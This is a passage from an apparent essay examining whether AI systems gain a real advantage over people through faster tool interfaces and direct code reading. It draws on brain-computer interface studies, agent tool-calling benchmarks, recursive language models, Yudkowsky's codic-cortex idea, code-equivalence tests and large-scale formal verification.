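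People also don't always work at their limit. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had eleven people follow a moving target with a joystick. They separated the tracking people could do by predicting the target's path from the corrections they had to make as it moved. The information rate for corrections ranged from 1 to 12 bits per second and was higher when the target was harder to predict. Lam and Zénon conclude that people put in as much mental effort as the task makes worthwhile, so we can infer little about someone's limit from a low rate on an easy task.

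The delay between a movement of the target and the corresponding correction was about 230 to 270 milliseconds for ten of the eleven people, so a program that responds in 100 milliseconds is faster than its user.

I think the most serious gap would be a fast inner stream of thought that never shows up in behaviour, since ruling one out would require looking inside the brain. In the August 2024 draft of their paper, Zheng and Meister conceded that nobody can test this directly, because experimenters can only find out what a brain has taken in by watching what the person does. The biomedical engineer Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, likewise treats the speed of such a stream as an open empirical question. He adds that a few words can convey a lot when speaker and listener share a language and a history, because the words only have to point to things both already know.

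A person can also think hard while producing very few bits per second. If a grandmaster considers a position for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves, the choice carries at most 5 bits, so her output is less than a hundredth of a bit per second. She has been working hard all that time, and a faster way of moving the piece would not help her. Zheng and Meister's figure measures the information that passes through a person, so it is useful for judging a connection but not for judging the mind behind it.

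### Wiring the brain to a computer

Brain-computer interfaces turn brain activity into commands for a machine. They offer a more direct test because they bypass the fingers. Elon Musk has said that one reason he founded the implant company Neuralink is that fingers are slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he might as well use a telephone.

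The longest detailed record is in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). The participant is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He is paralysed and his speech is badly impaired. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he intends, and a language model turns these estimates into the most likely words.

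The researchers asked him to repeat sentences shown on a screen, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When he tried to speak aloud, he averaged about 31 words per minute and the software got more than 99% of the words right. When he only mouthed the words, he reached about 50 per minute with 96.5% accuracy. He also used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, saying whatever he liked, at an average of 56 words per minute. By his own ratings, the software got 53% of those sentences exactly right at first. He corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct and the rest as wrong.

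At five letters per word and 1 bit per letter, 56 words per minute is 4.7 bits per second. That is slightly faster than the average typist among the Finnish volunteers and less than half as fast as an expert. Earlier implants reached similar speeds. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of trials, lists a record of 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000, compared with about 160 for natural conversation. According to *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, most of the public information about Neuralink's own trial comes from registrations and company posts.

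Pointing with an implant is even slower. Card and colleagues measured 2.9 bits per second when their participant moved a cursor to targets on a grid. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different pointing test and reported 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 for the Brainfingers headset.

These results are very valuable to people who can't speak or move, and they show that muscles can be the bottleneck when disease has damaged the route to them. They are weaker evidence about healthy people. The electrodes pick up attempted mouth movements, so the brain has already planned the words, and an interface that read an earlier stage might conceivably be faster. Jiang doubts that it would be faster by orders of magnitude. Such an interface would also pick up words that a person is only considering or is trying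 not to say, and the person would still have to choose which ones to send. Jiang expects more electrodes to improve accuracy and reliability, with diminishing returns in speed as forming intentions becomes the limit.

### Would a faster connection have helped the programmer?

The programmer who spent an afternoon speeding up her search program typed thirty lines, perhaps 1,200 characters. At the average typing speed of 51 words per minute, that takes less than five minutes, about 2% of a four-hour afternoon. By Amdahl's law, an interface that took the code from her brain instantly would make the job about 1.02 times as fast. Even if she typed code at half the speed of ordinary prose, the gain would be only 4%.

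Reading takes longer. A program of 10,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, has 400,000 characters, and at 28 to 45 characters per second a programmer would need between two and a half and four hours just to run her eyes over it. Bandwidth does limit her here. But if Zheng and Meister are right, feeding the text straight into her optic nerve wouldn't help, because she already reads about as fast as she can understand the words. Code is probably slower to read than the prose those speeds are based on.

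The first premise of the argument for self-improving AI, that an AI system escapes the limits of senses and muscles, is true but explains rather little, because people's eyes and hands don't hold them back in most intellectual work. This weakens Musk's hopes for a high-bandwidth link much more than Engelbart's hopes for his writing machine, since faster typing was never the machine's main point.

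An AI system's advantage would have to come from thinking faster about what reaches it or from doing many things at once. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. A company can run a thousand copies of a model. Software can also act much faster than people in some settings, and researchers who test programs against human StarCraft players have to slow the programs to a human rate of actions to make the contest fair. None of this requires an unusual connection to the tools. An AI system that saw the programmer's files through the same fifty-line window would still finish first if it could work through each screenful faster than she could. If it couldn't, having the whole program at once would help it much less.

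## Do today's AI agents use tools much as people do?

A model that processes text faster than any person may still use its tools much as people do. An agent writes a command, waits while it runs, reads the output and writes the next command. The model and the tool exchange only text, which has to fit into a limited window. A programmer at a terminal follows the same steps. Other agents resemble people even more closely, because they look at a picture of the screen, choose a point to click, and look again. Sceptics conclude that access to code gives an AI system roughly what it gives a programmer, whose scripts save her a lot of work without making her much better at writing scripts.

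The way tool calls work supports the view that AI agents use tools much as people do. The model doesn't run its tools itself, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models. The model doesn't normally see the tools' code either. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as a name, a description, a list of parameters and the program itself, and only the first three go into the context window. An agent can open the program's file if the harness allows it, but that takes another tool call, and the code arrives as text, as it would for a person.

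Agents also have to learn a badly described tool by trying it. In one of Hallinan and colleagues' tests, an agent played chess by choosing among several programs that suggest moves, without being told which were strong. A second model read the records of earlier attempts and rewrote the tool descriptions to match what had happened. Across all the tests, this method did 18.6% better on average than existing ones. A person who kept notes on which of several unlabelled programs to trust would probably improve in much the same way.

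### One tool call from start to finish

AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, contains an example of a complete tool call. The example uses an old model, but the steps are the same today. The tool, top_song, looks up the top song on a radio station. The developer's application sends the model the user's question and the tool's name, description and one parameter, the station's call sign. This comes to 375 tokens. The model replies with a 36-token structured request that gives the tool's name and the call sign WZPZ, then stops.

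The application now runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation as text. Then it sends the model the whole conversation again, including the tool description and the model's own request. The model makes another pass over all of it and either answers the user or asks for another tool. Hallinan and colleagues write the loop as

s ~ P(s | q, T), then r = e(a), then s′ ~ P(s′ | q, T, c, r).

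Here q is the user's question and T is the set of tool names, descriptions and parameters. The model samples its output s from a probability distribution that depends on q and T. If s contains a call c with arguments a, the harness runs the program e on those arguments and gets the result r. The model then continues from the text with r added. The program e appears only in the middle step, which doesn't involve the model.

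Tool descriptions take up space in the model's context window. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the descriptions of 58 tools from five common workplace services use about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything, and the company has seen descriptions use 134,000. Each pass of the model also takes between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds, so twenty lookups made one at a time require at least twenty such waits.

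A programmer remembers her last few commands, but a model has to receive the whole session again before each new one, and this rereading can make up most of the text it processes. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 174 tasks in a simulated software company. With a fixed catalogue of 60 tools, Opus 4.8 processed 945,000 tokens per task on average, although the tool calls and their results came to only about 20,000 tokens in a typical task. Of the 929,000 input tokens, 855,000 were text the provider had already processed and cached, which makes rereading cheaper.

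Mak and colleagues gave the models only a shell, a program that runs the commands a user types. A typical task took about 13 commands and a little under three minutes, or very roughly one command every 13 seconds, including thinking time. A quick programmer could match that pace for simple commands.

### Does the design of the interface matter?

In their 2024 paper *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued that agents were "a new category of end user" and should have software designed for them. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that people had reported in open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that the project's tests pass. With its weights unchanged, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of 300 such problems through an ordinary Linux shell and 18.0% through commands the researchers had designed for it.

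The new commands opened a file 100 lines at a time, replaced a range of lines in one step and showed the result, and rejected edits that broke the rules of the programming language. Yang and colleagues then changed these features one by one:

| Interface given to the same model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 18.0% |
| No check for broken edits | 15.0% |
| 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
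| Whole file at once | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one by one, as in an editor for people | 12.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |

With the one-by-one search, the agent tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or space in its context window, and it did worse than with no search command at all (15.7%). Yang and colleagues' explanation is that people can skip what they don't need, while every token in a model's context window adds to the cost and irrelevant text can mislead the model. This model also did worse when it saw a whole file at once than when it saw the file through a window only twice the size of the one the programmer used to view her search program.

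Later models need much less help. The SWE-bench team now compares models in a bare shell with no special commands. Vals AI, a company that tests models, used the same approach to rank them on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked. Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% of them by September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark because scores have little room left to rise. These problems differ from the 300 used in 2024, so the two results aren't exactly comparable. In the same ranking, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the bare shell and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, though the Codex run cost half as much per problem and may have involved less work.

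Mak and colleagues found something similar outside programming. On the tasks from the simulated software company, agents using the shell outscored agents using a catalogue of purpose-built tools by 21.8 points with one model and 24.5 with the other. The researchers wrote that catalogue themselves because the benchmark didn't include one, so a better catalogue might have narrowed the gap. On 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, where the tools came with the benchmark, the shell's lead was only 4.8 to 7.4 points. Giving the agents the tools as well as the shell produced no detectable gain.

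The interface clearly still matters, but the one that did best is the shell, which programmers have used for decades. This is some evidence against the prediction in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) that software will need redesigning for machines. The paper treats special interfaces like SWE-agent's as a stopgap until that happens. One likely reason for the shell's success is that AI companies train their leading models to use it, as Mak and colleagues point out. If so, these models have partly absorbed the shell, though in training and not through their own practice.

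Agents that work through screenshots do worse than agents that work through a terminal. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a harness that gives the model only a terminal. To use a website, the model writes a program that controls the browser, and it sees a screenshot only when it asks for one. On 200 long browsing tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 33.5% of the time by clicking on screenshots and 77.5% through the terminal. On the hardest tasks, the rates were 3.7% and 69.7%.

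On a set of desktop tasks, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol gained less when it switched from screenshots to text. Its average partial-credit score rose from 62.7% to 67.9%, at about a third of the cost, but the share of tasks it finished hardly changed (27.3% and 27.6%). When Lu and colleagues took away the files where the agent could keep notes and scripts, its partial-credit score fell to 55.5%, lower than with screenshots. The files therefore mattered at least as much on these tasks as the switch to text.

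People and screen-using agents are also less alike than they look. *Affora* (2026) points out that a web page can give a person many visual hints about what to press while exposing only part of that structure to software. A person and an agent using the same page may therefore be working from different information.

### Letting a script do the reading

A shell command can do several things in one step. About 94% of the shell commands in Mak and colleagues' software company combined operations, for instance by passing the output of one program into another. Programmatic tool calling lets a model combine calls to other tools in a similar way. The model writes a short program that calls the tools, and the harness runs it. The results go to the program, and only what it prints at the end enters the model's context window.

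Suppose a manager asks which of 20 employees have overspent their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model fetches each person's expenses in turn, reads more than 2,000 items and adds them up in text. With programmatic tool calling, it writes about twenty lines of code that fetch the expenses, add them up and compare them with the limits, and it reads only the two or three names the code returns. In Anthropic's example, this reduces what the model reads from 200 kilobytes to one kilobyte.

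Scripts save more tokens when a result would otherwise pass through the model more than once. An agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another has to read the transcript and then write it out again. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 50,000 tokens, and the agent may make copying errors in long documents. A script can pass the transcript across directly. The script also lets the agent look up only the tool descriptions it needs. In Anthropic's example, the two changes together cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

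That example shows a favourable case, and the measured gains are smaller. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports tests in which models wrote code to filter web pages before reading them. Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6% on questions whose answers are hard to find online, and from 69.8% to 77.3% on questions with many answers. Across two models and both tests, scores rose by 11 points on average (Anthropic calls this 11%) and input tokens fell by 24%. Opus 4.6's total price still rose, apparently because writing the code cost more than the filtering saved.

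In some work, a script has nothing to filter. On a test of customer-service conversations, where each call depends on how the model interprets the previous result, Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that calling tools from a script left scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%. Screen-control tools can't be called from a script, so an agent that clicks has to look at every screenshot itself. Mak and colleagues also found that models are not yet very reliable at writing programs that call tools. In the simulated company, 65% of the calls that ran such programs succeeded, compared with 92% of plain shell commands.

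Scripts weaken one part of the text-interface objection, because most of what the tools exchange no longer has to reach the model. Everything that does reach it is still text. The rest of the objection still holds, because programmers have used scripts to join programs together for as long as there have been shells.

### Can a tool behind a text connection make a model more capable?

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proved that a tool can do more than save a model effort, even when the model uses it through text.

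Their first proof imagines a function H that returns m random bits for every new input, and the same bits whenever it gets that input again. Cryptographic functions such as SHA-256 are practical approximations. Suppose that solving a problem requires the value of H for a particular input. A model that can call H writes one short request and gets the answer. The same model without the tool can only guess, so

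P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ.

If m is 20, the model is about a million times less likely to produce the solution without the tool, and if m is 256, as it is for SHA-256, it is about 10⁷⁷ times less likely. Whatever probability we reasonably count as a real chance of success, some problems are solvable only with the tool.

The second proof concerns length and applies to problems that a model could in principle solve by reasoning in words. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write. Doing the checks in words would take at least ten million tokens, ten times what the largest current context windows hold. For a context window of any size, some problems are large enough that the reasoning in words won't fit but the program will. The budget script saves so much for the same reason, as its length hardly depends on the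 number of expenses.

Lin and Xu tested the idea on 512 hard mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, allowing 256 attempts at each problem. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version that could run Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The Python version was about 9% ahead even on problems that depend mostly on mathematical insight. It had also been through extra training, while the text-only version in this comparison seems to have been the original model, so part of the gain may have come from the training.

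Neither proof depends on how fast or how close the connection is. Both would hold equally well for a person with a pocket calculator, or for someone who could telephone a friend who knows H. They show that a narrow text connection can extend what a model can do, but not that the model is more tightly coupled to its tools than people are.

Lin and Xu also trained the model to use its tool sooner. It began to run code after about 1,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 4,000, and it ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

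### Inputs that stay outside the window

A script can count, add and search for fixed words, but many questions about a long text require understanding each part of it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the script call the model.

Normally the harness puts the user's whole input into the context window. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the harness stores it as a variable in a running Python program and gives the model its length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code that prints a passage, cuts the text into pieces, or sends each piece to another copy of a model with a question about it. A few lines of code can make thousands of these calls in a loop. The program stores the answers in variables, and the model sees only a short extract of anything the program prints. The model can also assemble its final answer in a variable,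 so the answer can be longer than anything it could write in one go.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5 mini for the copies. One test had questions about 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 alone could not fit them in its window and scored zero, while the recursive version got 91.3% right at an average cost of 99 cents per question. The recursive version also did better when the text fitted easily in the window, so the gain doesn't come only from making room. In a test that required comparing almost every pair of entries in a list of about 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. The recursive version scored 58.0, and 76.0 when copies could call further copies, up to three levels deep.

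The copies don't always help. On the 1,000 documents, the coding agent OpenCode scored 94.0% when the researchers just put the documents in files it could search. With a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, mistakes in the code tended to multiply when copies called further copies. GPT-5.2 improved from 38.7% to 50.6% on a test of long chains of reasoning, but its score on the mathematics part fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. That score rose to 32.0% after the researchers gave it hints about how to divide up the problems.

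### A one-megabyte log file

Suppose a web service fails overnight and leaves a one-megabyte log of everything it did, about a million characters. At the average adult reading speed given earlier, 21 to 25 characters per second, a person would need 11 to 13 hours to read it.

The number of tokens in a megabyte depends on the kind of text. Deja (2026), in *tok*, measured the same small document in two formats and found 4.4 characters per token in a plain notation and 3.0 in XML, which is full of labels and brackets. At those rates, a megabyte is between 230,000 and 330,000 tokens. At the usual rule of thumb of four characters per token, it is 250,000, about a quarter of the million-token window of Claude Opus 5.

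Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second, and about 2.5 times as fast in a more expensive mode, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* reports 78.1 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. At three quarters of a word per token, 52.8 and 78.1 tokens per second are about 2,400 and 3,500 words per minute, or 20 to 30 times as fast as an expert typist.

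Reading speed is harder to estimate. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro processed 1,900 to 3,200 tokens per second over a whole programming task. Much of that was probably old text that the model was rereading from a cache, which inflates the figure, but the time also included writing and running programs, which lowers it. At that rate, a model would read the log in roughly one to two minutes. Lu and colleagues give GPT-5.6 Sol's current price as $4 per million input tokens, so reading the log once costs $1.

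Nobody needs to read a whole log file if the useful entries contain the word ERROR. Anthropic's guide to programmatic tool calling includes a script of about six lines that fetches a log, keeps the lines with that word, and prints how many there are along with the last ten. The script is about 250 characters long, or perhaps 80 tokens.

| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log | 11–13 hours | 1–2 minutes |
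| Write the script | About 1 minute, at 51 words per minute | 1–2 seconds |
| Read the count and ten lines of 100 characters | 40–50 seconds | One more pass, perhaps a second or two |

The script cuts what the model reads from 250,000 tokens to about 300, but it helps the person even more. When both have to read everything, the agent is something like 400 times as fast as the person. When both use the script, the agent is perhaps 20 times as fast, not counting the time either spends thinking. On a job like this one, a good tool narrows the gap, and the sceptics are right that the tool itself gives the AI system no special advantage.

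The gap returns when no fixed word marks the useful entries. For example, someone may want to know which failed logins look like confused customers and which look like an attack. This takes some judgement about every line, so a person is back to reading for 12 hours. A harness could divide the log among 25 copies of a model, each reading 10,000 tokens and writing a short note. If the copies ran at the same time, all the notes would be ready within seconds. Zhang and colleagues' system made its calls one after another, so they didn't measure this saving. The reading would still cost about $1, because the total amount of text is the same. A person could share the work among 25 colleagues, who would need about half an hour each, but she would have to find them, explain the job and pay them.

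People and agents also differ in recall, though by less than it may seem. After 12 hours of reading, few people could repeat a particular line exactly. Models can now reliably find a single phrase in a million tokens, as Zhang and colleagues note, but they do much worse on questions that depend on nearly every line. GPT-5 scored 44% on one such test with 131,000 tokens, about half the length of the log. For exact recall, searching the file on disk is better than relying on either kind of memory, and the person can do that as well as the agent can.

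Unlike a person, the model receives the whole conversation again at every step, so keeping the log in the context window for ten more steps would also mean processing another 2.5 million tokens, even if caching greatly reduced the computation for most of them. An agent therefore has its own reason to leave the log on disk and look at small parts of it, much as a programmer would.

In 2026 the programmer can also write a script that sends each piece of the log to a model, and get the notes almost as soon as the agent would. But the model would have made the judgements in them, and she would still have to read the notes at her own speed.

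## Can AI systems understand code better than people by reading it directly?

A model can read a megabyte of text in a minute or two, but access to every file of a tool helps it little unless it can tell what the code does. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI would be far better at this than any person, because people lack the kind of sense for programs that they have for shapes, and he saw no reason why an AI should have the same limitation.

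### A sense for code

*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes how a person reads a program that plays tic-tac-toe. She works out what each line does and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, she loses track of how the lines connect to the whole, and from then on she reasons about what the code is supposed to do instead of the code itself.

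An AI with a "codic cortex", which would process code as the brain's visual cortex processes images, would perceive all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice a missing safety check as directly as a person sees the edge of a knife. Yudkowsky suggested that it might develop this perception by simulating each line on, say, a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones. He did not count compilers, or decompilers, which turn machine instructions back into source code, as having such a sense, because a sense has to belong to a mind that forms concepts from what it perceives.

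What would it mean to see a program? Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, answers that a sense picks out what stays the same while appearances change. A chess pawn still looks like the same pawn when someone tips it slightly, although the light reaching the eye is different. His test case for code is a pair of programs for the Fibonacci numbers, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In the programming language Python, the recursive version, which calls itself, could be:

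```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The iterative version uses a loop:

```
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The two versions have hardly a line in common, so a reader needs a short argument to see that they agree. After k turns of the loop, a holds the k-th Fibonacci number (counting from zero) and b holds the next one. This is true at the start, when a is 0 and b is 1. If it is true after k turns, it is still true after k + 1, because the next turn sets a to the old b and b to the sum of the old a and b. After n turns, a is therefore the n-th Fibonacci number, which is what the recursive version returns. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to perceive the two as one algorithm in two "orientations", without having to go through such an argument.

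He compared human programmers to painters without a visual cortex, who have to work one pixel at a time. He expected that an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched them in general intelligence.

### Does a program have a look?

Some readers of Yudkowsky's writing thought he had underrated learned skill. Painters have to train their eye for colour and shape, and most listeners can't name the harmonies of their favourite tunes, although they have good ears. A programmer with twenty years of practice may therefore not be missing anything essential.

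Others doubted that a sense could handle code. Vision discards detail, which works for a wall because one square foot is much like the next, but one wrong character can change everything a program does. Even the Fibonacci programs are not quite the same. Given −1, the recursive version returns −1 and the iterative version returns 0. Given 40, the recursive version calls itself about 331 million times, while the iterative version loops 40 times. These critics argued that beyond a certain complexity, any reader has to step through the code branch by branch. Reading also has a hard limit, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

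Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He wrote that a sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably pick out the wrong information, since human vision beyond the first layer of the retina also works only on the kinds of scenes found in the world. A sense for the kind of code people write would be enough for most purposes.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* raises a different objection. It argues that programming is about the hardest thing people do, so an AI would need its whole mind to do it well. It considers it improbable that an AI would have a special organ much better at programming than the rest of its mind is at everything else. It grants that computers are much faster at the detailed bookkeeping in programming, but sees no reason why that advantage should extend to designing new concepts or understanding the program's subject.

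### How language models learned to read code

Language models learned code the way they learned English, by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text, without anyone building a codic cortex by hand. The text includes source code, manuals, bug reports and people explaining programs to one another. Predicting the next line of a program is easier for a model that keeps track of what the earlier lines did.

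Developers then added practice, in which the model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Meta went further with its Code World Model, released in 2025, by training it partly on records of how a program's variables changed as each line ran. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion of simulating every line on many inputs.

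The result partly resembles what he described. A model takes in a whole program at once if it fits in the context window, and it responds to patterns in code that nobody programmed it to look for. But the same weights also write letters and answer questions about history, so the model has no separate organ for code, which is roughly what the Foresight writer expected. The model gained the skill through practice, though far more than a person could fit into a lifetime.

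### Predicting what a program will do

One way to test whether a reader understands a program is to ask for its output without letting the reader run it. *CRUXEval* (Gu et al., 2024) used 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input and the matching output. In one task, the model saw the function and the input and had to give the output. In the other, it saw the function and the output and had to find an input that would produce it. GPT-4 did best, getting 81% of the outputs and 75% of the inputs right when it wrote out its reasoning first.

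Such a test can catch a reader who recognises the Fibonacci loop without tracing it. Suppose the loop is changed to start with a = 3 and b = 1 and runs seven times. The value of a goes through 3, 1, 4, 5, 9, 14, 23 and 37, so the correct answer is 37, but a reader who recognises the program at a glance will answer 13, the seventh Fibonacci number.

GPT-4 did best when it wrote out its reasoning, which fits the critics' view that readers have to step through code. There is reason to expect this of any language model, because producing one token takes a fixed amount of computation, however long the program would run. The model therefore has to work through a long loop in writing. Lin and Xu showed that an agent can avoid that work by running the program.

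### Proofs for 123 libraries

GPT-4 is several generations old, and by 2026 models were solving much harder problems about what code does. Some of the best evidence comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should on every input the proof covers. The argument about the Fibonacci loop is a tiny example. For a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.

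Formally verifying code used to be extremely slow. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of AI help with proofs, found that Anthropic's coding agent could finish many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a person to manage the project.

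By October 2026 the work had grown much larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that software automatically converted each existing fuzz test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. Claude then had to prove the statement. Testing could not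 cover every such input, since there are about 2 to the power of 500 million of them.

While building the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One bug, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

Claude's proofs are about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof, but most of them show only that a program won't crash or misuse memory, whereas the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude's proofs apply to 239 entry points (places where a test calls into a library), and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard, which is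 closer to the kind of result proved for seL4.

Claude did all this on machine instructions, which people rarely choose to read at length. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof, produced by AI models with guidance from human experts, for a complete program on x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. Because the work is done on the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. Machine instructions are at least a sequence of definite steps, unlike a model's own weights.

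### Rebuilding the source code of games

A compiler throws away most of what makes a program readable, including variable names and the programmer's comments. Hobbyists who decompile video games try to recreate source code from the compiled game to run it on new machines, modify it or look for glitches. In matching decompilation, the new source must compile into exactly the same machine code as the original.

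*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported in October that the hobbyist site decomp.dev was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. The site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that matching a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had become much better at following complicated directions, tracking down names in other sources, and writing natural-looking code. A few weeks later, *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reported that some decompilation communities had given up.

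Encounter still thought that good results needed guidance, human input and code review. Anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a basic working version of a game, but many were "half-baked" and barely functional. The site had shown each project's progress as a percentage to keep volunteers motivated, and people were now using AI tokens just to raise it.

### How much of this is reading, and how much is checking?

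In both cases the model could get immediate, automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) gives this as the reason rebuilding games suits AI agents. Ten months before Anthropic's result, Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that writing proofs was one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense they invent and the agent tries again.

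A fast checker can make a mediocre reader look like a very good one. Suppose a model proposes a correct next step of a proof with probability p. After n independent attempts, the chance that it has found one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. The checker matters even more for long proofs. If a model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right half the time, it would write the whole proof correctly in one go about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries. If the checker tests each step as the model writes it, the model needs only about 2,000 tries at single steps.

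The model still has to supply a reasonable p. A 30-character line has about 10⁴³ possible spellings even with only 27 characters to choose from, so a program that typed at random would have almost no chance of finding one, even with the best checker. People have had proof checkers for decades, and the seL4 team needed 20 person-years with one, so the checker can't be the reason Claude did so much more. The difference must come from the model, which can produce plausible steps quickly and cheaply for as long as someone pays to run it.

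Patience probably accounts for much of it. Yudkowsky listed doing highly repetitive work without boredom among the advantages of computer programs, whereas the Foresight writer expected any intelligent mind to get bored. Few people would willingly write hundreds of thousands of lines of proof for one small program. Much of this work is the kind of bookkeeping that the Foresight writer conceded computers would do better. The fuzz tests had already settled what to prove, and deciding that is closer to the part the writer thought would stay hard.

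In decompilation, too, the check covers only part of what a good reader would know. A function named "fib" and one named "f17" can compile into identical machine code, so a perfect match doesn't show that the model knew what the function was for. The check also doesn't detect the equivalence Yudkowsky cared about, since the recursive and iterative Fibonacci programs normally compile into different instructions.

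Logic bugs are a better test of reading, because no automatic signal, such as a crash, confirms that a model has found one. A web shop that accepts the same discount voucher twice keeps running, but it breaks a rule that its developers had in mind and may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to look for such bugs and found that the simplest worked best. This is some evidence that success depends largely on the model's own reading, since adding more elaborate machinery didn't help. But the paper didn't compare models with people.

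### Where models still misread code

Wei and colleagues (2025) came close to running Yudkowsky's Fibonacci test in *EquiBench*. They generated 2,400 pairs of programs in four programming languages and asked 19 models whether the two programs in each pair would give the same output for every input. Some pairs came from tools that rewrite a program to make it faster or shorter, so two programs could look very different and still be equivalent. In the two hardest categories, the best scores were about 64% and 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The models often judged by how similar the two programs looked, a mistake that a sense for code was supposed to prevent. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones presumably do better.

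AI models can also read code correctly and still miss its purpose. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, accept that the bugs were real. But they point out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification, so the exercise does not establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove.

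For example, a model might prove that the two Fibonacci programs agree for every n from zero upwards, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. But if another part of the software sometimes passes in a negative number, the programs will still disagree, and someone has to know what the answer should be.

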